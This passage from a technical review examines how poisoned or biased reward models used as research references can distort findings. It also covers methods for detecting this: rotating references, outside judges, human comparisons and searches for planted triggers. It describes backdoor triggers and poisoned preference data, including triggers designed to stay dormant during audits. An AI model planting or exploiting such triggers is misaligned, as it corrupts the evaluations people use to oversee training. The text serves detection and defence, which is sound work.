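A team might use a poisoned reference model to judge whether a defence stops policies from learning harmful behaviour. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the defence can look safe whatever the policy does on triggered prompts. If some prompts contain it, the model may favour the harmful behaviour. Rando and Tramèr's reward model with 5% poison scored the harmful response higher in about 72% of triggered pairs. With that model as the judge, a policy that had learned the planted behaviour would look better than one that hadn't, and a defence that removed the behaviour would seem to lower quality. Rando and Tramèr avoided this problem by measuring harm with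 a clean reward model and deleting the trigger from each prompt before scoring, but a team can delete the trigger only if it knows about it.

A poisoned reference could also rank methods wrongly, as Tong and colleagues' judge did in an extreme form. Suppose the trigger is a turn of phrase in the response, and 2% of method A's responses contain it but none of method B's do. The same bonus of 5 standard deviations raises A's average score by 0.10 standard deviations. If the two methods are equally good, A's win rate against B rises from 50% to only about 51%, because a response can't do more than win its comparison. Using win rates therefore limits the damage, though some of the leads between mitigations described earlier were only one to three points. Without tampering, a method would use the phrase only by coincidence, but somebody who controlled both the reference and a method could arrange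 it.

The damage can outlast the study if the researchers publish their proxies or labelled pairs. There is no evidence that anybody poisoned ArmoRM, but a bias planted in it would probably have passed through its labels to the first Skywork-Reward models, and perhaps to the many models derived from them. A trigger based on a rare word probably wouldn't have spread this way, because a chat model wrote the questions in the data that ArmoRM labelled and would hardly ever have used the word.

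### What outsiders can check about Skywork-Reward-V2

The second-generation Skywork models are natural candidates for a reference. Liu and colleagues trained them on 26 million preference pairs, which they selected from 40 million collected from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face. Only about a million of the 26 million came from the stage guided by human annotators. The rest came from an automatic stage, which kept a pair's existing label whenever the reward model's confidence in it was high enough.

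This filter would probably catch many crudely reversed labels, but it would be weaker against planted responses that are also good answers. The most common type of poisoned pair in *Best-of-Venom* paired a well-written planted response with one that people had rejected. A clean reward model agreed with the poisoned label on 58% of these pairs in Anthropic's data and 80% in the Reddit data. If 26 million pairs were spread evenly over 40 sources, each source would have 650,000 pairs, or 2.5% of the total. One entirely poisoned source of that size would therefore fall within the range of effective rates in the table. Nothing suggests that this happened.

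As of July 2025, outsiders couldn't examine the pairs. Zhilin Wang noted that month in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that the developers had released the 80,000 pairs behind the first generation but not the new collection, and had no plans to release it. With access, researchers could look for words that tend to accompany surprising labels, or retrain a model without a suspect source. That would not settle whether the data was poisoned, because planted responses can look almost the same as genuine ones, and safety data contains harmful prompts anyway.

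Checking the model file doesn't help much either. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, a safe file format can stop a downloaded model from running malicious code but not from behaving maliciously, and there is no standard way to verify a model's integrity across platforms.

Outsiders can still test the model's scores. Wang suspected that one version, trained on all 40 million pairs, had overfitted to JudgeBench, a public benchmark. In 154 of the benchmark's questions, the prompt asks the model to repeat the letter of its answer five times. Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, which shouldn't affect which response is right. The 40-million-pair model's accuracy fell by 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other 8B Skywork models lost 4.6 to 5.9 points. The result is a sign of overfitting rather than poisoning,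 but it shows that outsiders can detect a model's dependence on a superficial pattern without seeing its training data. However, Wang could find the pattern by reading the benchmark's prompts, and somebody looking for a planted trigger wouldn't know which pattern to remove.

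## Checking the reference against other models and people

Researchers usually don't know what is wrong with their reference model, so they can't test for a particular fault. They can compare its scores with something else, such as other reward models, answers that a program can verify, an outside judge or people's choices. A comparison can reveal only the errors that the two sides don't share.

### Rotating the reference

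Most studies treat one reward model as the truth. In the experiment described earlier, Wen and colleagues used each of ten reward models as the reference in turn. The models shared a base, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and about 105,000 preference pairs, and differed only in how many of the labels the team had reversed. The team optimized a policy against each model, with best-of-n and with PPO, and scored the results with all ten. Ten policies per method therefore covered 90 reference-proxy pairs.

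For each combination, the team recorded how often the proxy and the reference ranked two responses the same way, and the resulting policy's gain as a share of the gain from optimizing against the reference itself. Agreement predicted the gain moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies with similar agreement could lead to very different policies, and the proxy with the highest agreement often didn't produce the best one. The average reciprocal rank of its policy was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, where always coming first would give 1 and always coming second would give 0.5.

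The answer also depended on which model was the reference. Two models agree with each other equally often whichever one counts as the truth, but the loss from using one as a proxy for the other changed when the roles were reversed. The loss values were more extreme under PPO. A proxy can therefore look adequate in one study and poor in another that uses the same two models in opposite roles.

In an appendix, the team compared a pool of Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B to 72B trained on the same data with a pool of models trained on increasing amounts of data. Agreement predicted the gain much less well in the second pool. For PPO with no KL penalty, the paper gives a rank correlation of 0.61 in one table and 0.48 in another for the same reward models, probably because of noise between training runs.

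Rotation can reveal findings that depend on one model's quirks, but not errors the whole pool shares. Random label reversals make the models noisier without giving them different systematic preferences. If the shared data or base model led all ten to overrate long answers, every rotation would contain the same error.

The full design takes a lot of compute. Best-of-n alone took about 35 million scores (2,733 prompts, 1,280 responses each and ten models). A study that compares mitigations can run a reduced version by saving each method's test responses and rescoring them with other public reward models. Six methods, 1,000 prompts and three extra references need only 18,000 scores. However, rescoring changes only the final measure. The proxies were still trained on the original reference's labels, and testing the effect of those labels means labelling and training again, which takes far more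 compute. In the project by Wang and colleagues, the main grid of reinforcement-learning runs took 362 GPU hours, while a category covering judging, behavioural tests and some of the scoring took 59.

### Choosing a second reference

A cheaper option is to add one more reference and report how often the two agree. Suppose each of them matches people's average judgement on a share a of pairs, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

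agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

If two models are each right on 85% of pairs (a = 0.85, as in the earlier worked example) and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 74.5% of pairs. The two Skywork models that Wang and colleagues used agreed on 91.4%. With independent mistakes, each would have to be right on 95.5% of pairs to agree that often. If each were right on only 85%, both would be wrong on 10.7% of pairs, and about seven in ten of each model's mistakes would also be the other's. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which is the case. Even unrelated models normally share some mistakes, because the same pairs are hard for both.

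Reward models trained on the same preference data can still differ if they are built on different base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used exhaustive token search, which scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's vocabulary as the answer to a question. The questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", were put to ten leading reward models. Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, and models built on Gemma to words about love and relationships. In earlier work that the paper cites, the base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how much reward models' rankings differed from one another.

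The team then trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model with identical settings on the 77,000 pairs behind Skywork v0.2. The gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a different dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap, and even then a Qwen-based model still differed from both. The tests used one-word answers, so they are weak evidence of how far the models would diverge on full responses.

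A different base model therefore gives a second reference some independence, but not enough on its own. Fein and colleagues found that reward models from three developers penalised hedged answers, so two references with different bases and developers could both overrate a confident policy. A study that uses Skywork v0.2 should avoid ArmoRM as its second reference, since ArmoRM supplied most of Skywork's labels and also has a Llama base. A better second reference would have a non-Llama base, a different developer and human-labelled preference data that excludes the Magpie pairs.

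Researchers can also measure how many mistakes two references share, using questions with known answers. Frick and colleagues released 2,555 such prompts in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, each with 32 responses that a program has marked as correct or incorrect. If two references each choose the wrong response in 30% of pairs of responses, and their mistakes are independent, both would be wrong in 9% of pairs. A much higher figure would suggest that the mistakes have a common source or that some of the questions are very hard.

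Researchers can use the same data to test a single reference without a judge. Skywork's first 8B model and ArmoRM chose the correct response in 70% and 71% of the mathematics pairs, but in only 52% and 54% of the coding pairs, barely better than guessing. The OffsetBias model was correct in 74% of the coding pairs. This test covers only correctness, so it would not detect a reference that overrates flattery in essays.

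A check should also use the same kind of prompts as the study. In the rotation experiment by Wen and colleagues, agreement on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, while agreement on any other category correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. PPO didn't show the same pattern.

### Adding an outside judge

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to check their reference, PairRM, a public model that compares two responses. They wanted to know which pairs are most worth paying people to label. A Llama 3 8B policy generated eight responses to each instruction, giving 28 possible pairs. The team used the changes training had made to the policy to estimate how strongly it favored one response in each pair. They then selected pairs for PairRM to label and trained the policy on those labels with DPO.

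PairRM and GPT-4 then separately compared the policy's answers with GPT-4's own on the AlpacaEval instructions. The researchers call a policy "hacked" if it improves according to PairRM but gets worse according to GPT-4. They don't report how many policies met this definition. They plot the win rates from both judges and conclude that labelling the pairs with the smallest predicted preference works better than labelling random pairs. Labelling the pairs with the largest predicted preference works worse than random, they conclude. They acknowledge that the synthetic labels may have introduced unknown biases, even with GPT-4 as a check.

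The definition of hacking is narrow because it requires GPT-4's verdict to get worse. In the earlier worked example, the policies trained on the biased and corrected proxies both improved in true quality, so neither would count as hacked, yet the reference ranked them in the wrong order. Checking a ranking requires comparing how each judge orders the methods.

One result in the paper allows that comparison. The researchers tried three ways of dividing 30,000 instructions among three rounds of training and measured the final win rates.

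| Instructions in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate by PairRM | Win rate by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

The judges agree on which policy is worst but not on which is best. Yang and colleagues conclude that starting with the most labels is slightly better than an even split and much better than ending with the most. The data don't support a conclusion that strong. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so each win rate has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points, and the largest gap in the table is 1.4 points. Because the policies answered the same instructions, the comparison is somewhat more precise than these errors suggest, but probably not precise enough to separate the top two.

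Outside judges also make mistakes. When Wang and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, their Gemma judges chose the same position both times in roughly 15% to 17% of pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 24%. A study that uses only one order would count these arbitrary choices as judgements. Haiku occasionally gave no verdict, mostly on arithmetic prompts, where it solved the problem instead of comparing the responses.

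An outside judge can also share the reference's errors, as GPT-4 may share ArmoRM's. But the 2,100 calls to Haiku cost only 29 cents in total, so it is hard to justify leaving out an outside judge.

### How many human comparisons a check needs

Comparing the reference with human judgments is the only direct way to test whether it represents human preferences. The most useful test is to have people compare the final responses of two methods, because this measures the lead that the study reports.

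Suppose that people really prefer method A's responses 55% of the time. The researchers want to distinguish this from 50% with a two-sided test at the 5% level, and they want an 80% chance of succeeding. A measured win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.5/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. To count as significant, the result has to be 1.96 standard errors away from 50%. To reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true win rate has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away. So

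0.05 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n,

which gives √n = 28 and n = 784.

The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, and labelling mistakes increase it further. If labellers choose the wrong response at random in 20% of comparisons, a true win rate of 55% appears as 53%, and the test needs almost three times as many comparisons.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Comparisons needed if 20% of choices are reversed |
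|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 545 |
| 56% | 545 | 1,510 |
| 55% | 784 | 2,180 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 13,600 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 54,400 |

In the earlier worked example, people preferred the mitigated proxy's choice 56% of the time, while the reference favored the other choice. About 545 reliable comparisons would probably have exposed the reversal. At two minutes each, they would take 18 hours, which most research groups could manage. Detecting leads of one to three points, like some of those between published mitigations, takes from 2,200 to nearly 20,000 comparisons. A modest human check can therefore confirm a large lead or catch a large reversal, but it can't rank five similar methods.

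A public voting site can supply more votes, but Frick and colleagues spread their Chatbot Arena votes over so many pairs of models that each pair received only about 190. Alone, 190 votes can distinguish a 60% win rate from 50%, but not a much smaller difference. They got narrower confidence intervals by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. They limited the experiment to nine reward models because of the cost. A synthetic study would avoid most of that cost because it has already trained its policies.

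Even a large human check can pass a reference that overrates convincing mistakes, if the labellers fall for them too.

### Looking for a trigger

None of these checks is likely to reveal a planted trigger if researchers look only at averages. If the trigger occurs in 0.1% of prompts, there is a 46% chance that 784 human comparisons contain no example of it, and each example that does appear changes only one vote.

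A second reference is more useful if researchers read the individual responses on which the two models differ most. If they rescale both sets of scores to a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between the scores is ρ, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)). The two references in the study by Wang and colleagues had a correlation of 0.925, so their gap has a standard deviation of 0.39. A planted bonus of 5 standard deviations in one of them would be about 13 times that size. With a correlation of 0.7, the bonus would still be more than six times the gap's standard deviation. Real scores have longer tails than a bell curve, so some ordinary disagreements would also be among the largest gaps, but the planted ones would probably be there too.

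Researchers should run this search on the labelled pairs as well as the test prompts, because the training set is much larger and so more likely to contain the trigger. The search fails if the study's prompts never contain the trigger, if the policy never writes the kind of response that earns the bonus, or if both references were trained on the same poisoned data. It would also miss a trigger designed to stay dormant in research and activate elsewhere.

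Exhaustive token search, which Christian and colleagues used, doesn't depend on the study's own data. It would probably reveal a reward model that strongly favors a company's name as a one-word answer. It would also find a single-token trigger in the response, but not a trigger in the prompt unless the researchers happened to include it. Trying every longer response would take too much computation. In earlier work, the same team extended the search to answers of several tokens, but only approximately.

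Newer proposals, such as auditing reward models on perturbed inputs (*Reward Auditor*, 2025), would face similar limits. Rewording a prompt could expose a rare-word trigger, since removing the word would change the score, but only if the original prompt contained the word. Wang and colleagues cite work on auditing games, which test whether people or AI agents can uncover an objective deliberately hidden in a language model. A similar game with poisoned reward models would measure how often each of these checks succeeds.

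### What a paper should report

The 2025 and 2026 proposals above concern audits more than reporting, but Wang and colleagues offer a good example of disclosure. They specified their main analyses in advance and published a log of later changes, noting what data they had seen when they made each one. According to one entry, they rewrote the judges' prompt after looking at the raw outputs and discarded all the earlier verdicts. Without the log, readers would not know that the prompt had needed fixing.

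For the reference model itself, a paper should report at least four things:

- The exact checkpoint and version, along with the prompt template and software. "Skywork-Reward 8B" could mean the first release or v0.2, which learned from slightly different data.
- Every role the reference had in the study. It may have labelled the training pairs, scored the results, chosen each method's settings, decided when training stopped or supplied some of the reward.
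- Its agreement with an outside judge from an unrelated model family, with both orders tested and undecided pairs counted. The test should include responses from the optimized policies. Wen and colleagues found that for PPO, a proxy's agreement with the reference predicted results best on pairs that set a high-ranked response against a middling one. For best-of-n, the best test set middling responses against poor ones.
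- Whether the ranking of methods survives a change of reference, with the results under each reference shown separately. The paper should also state whether the new reference only rescored the responses or relabelled the training pairs too.
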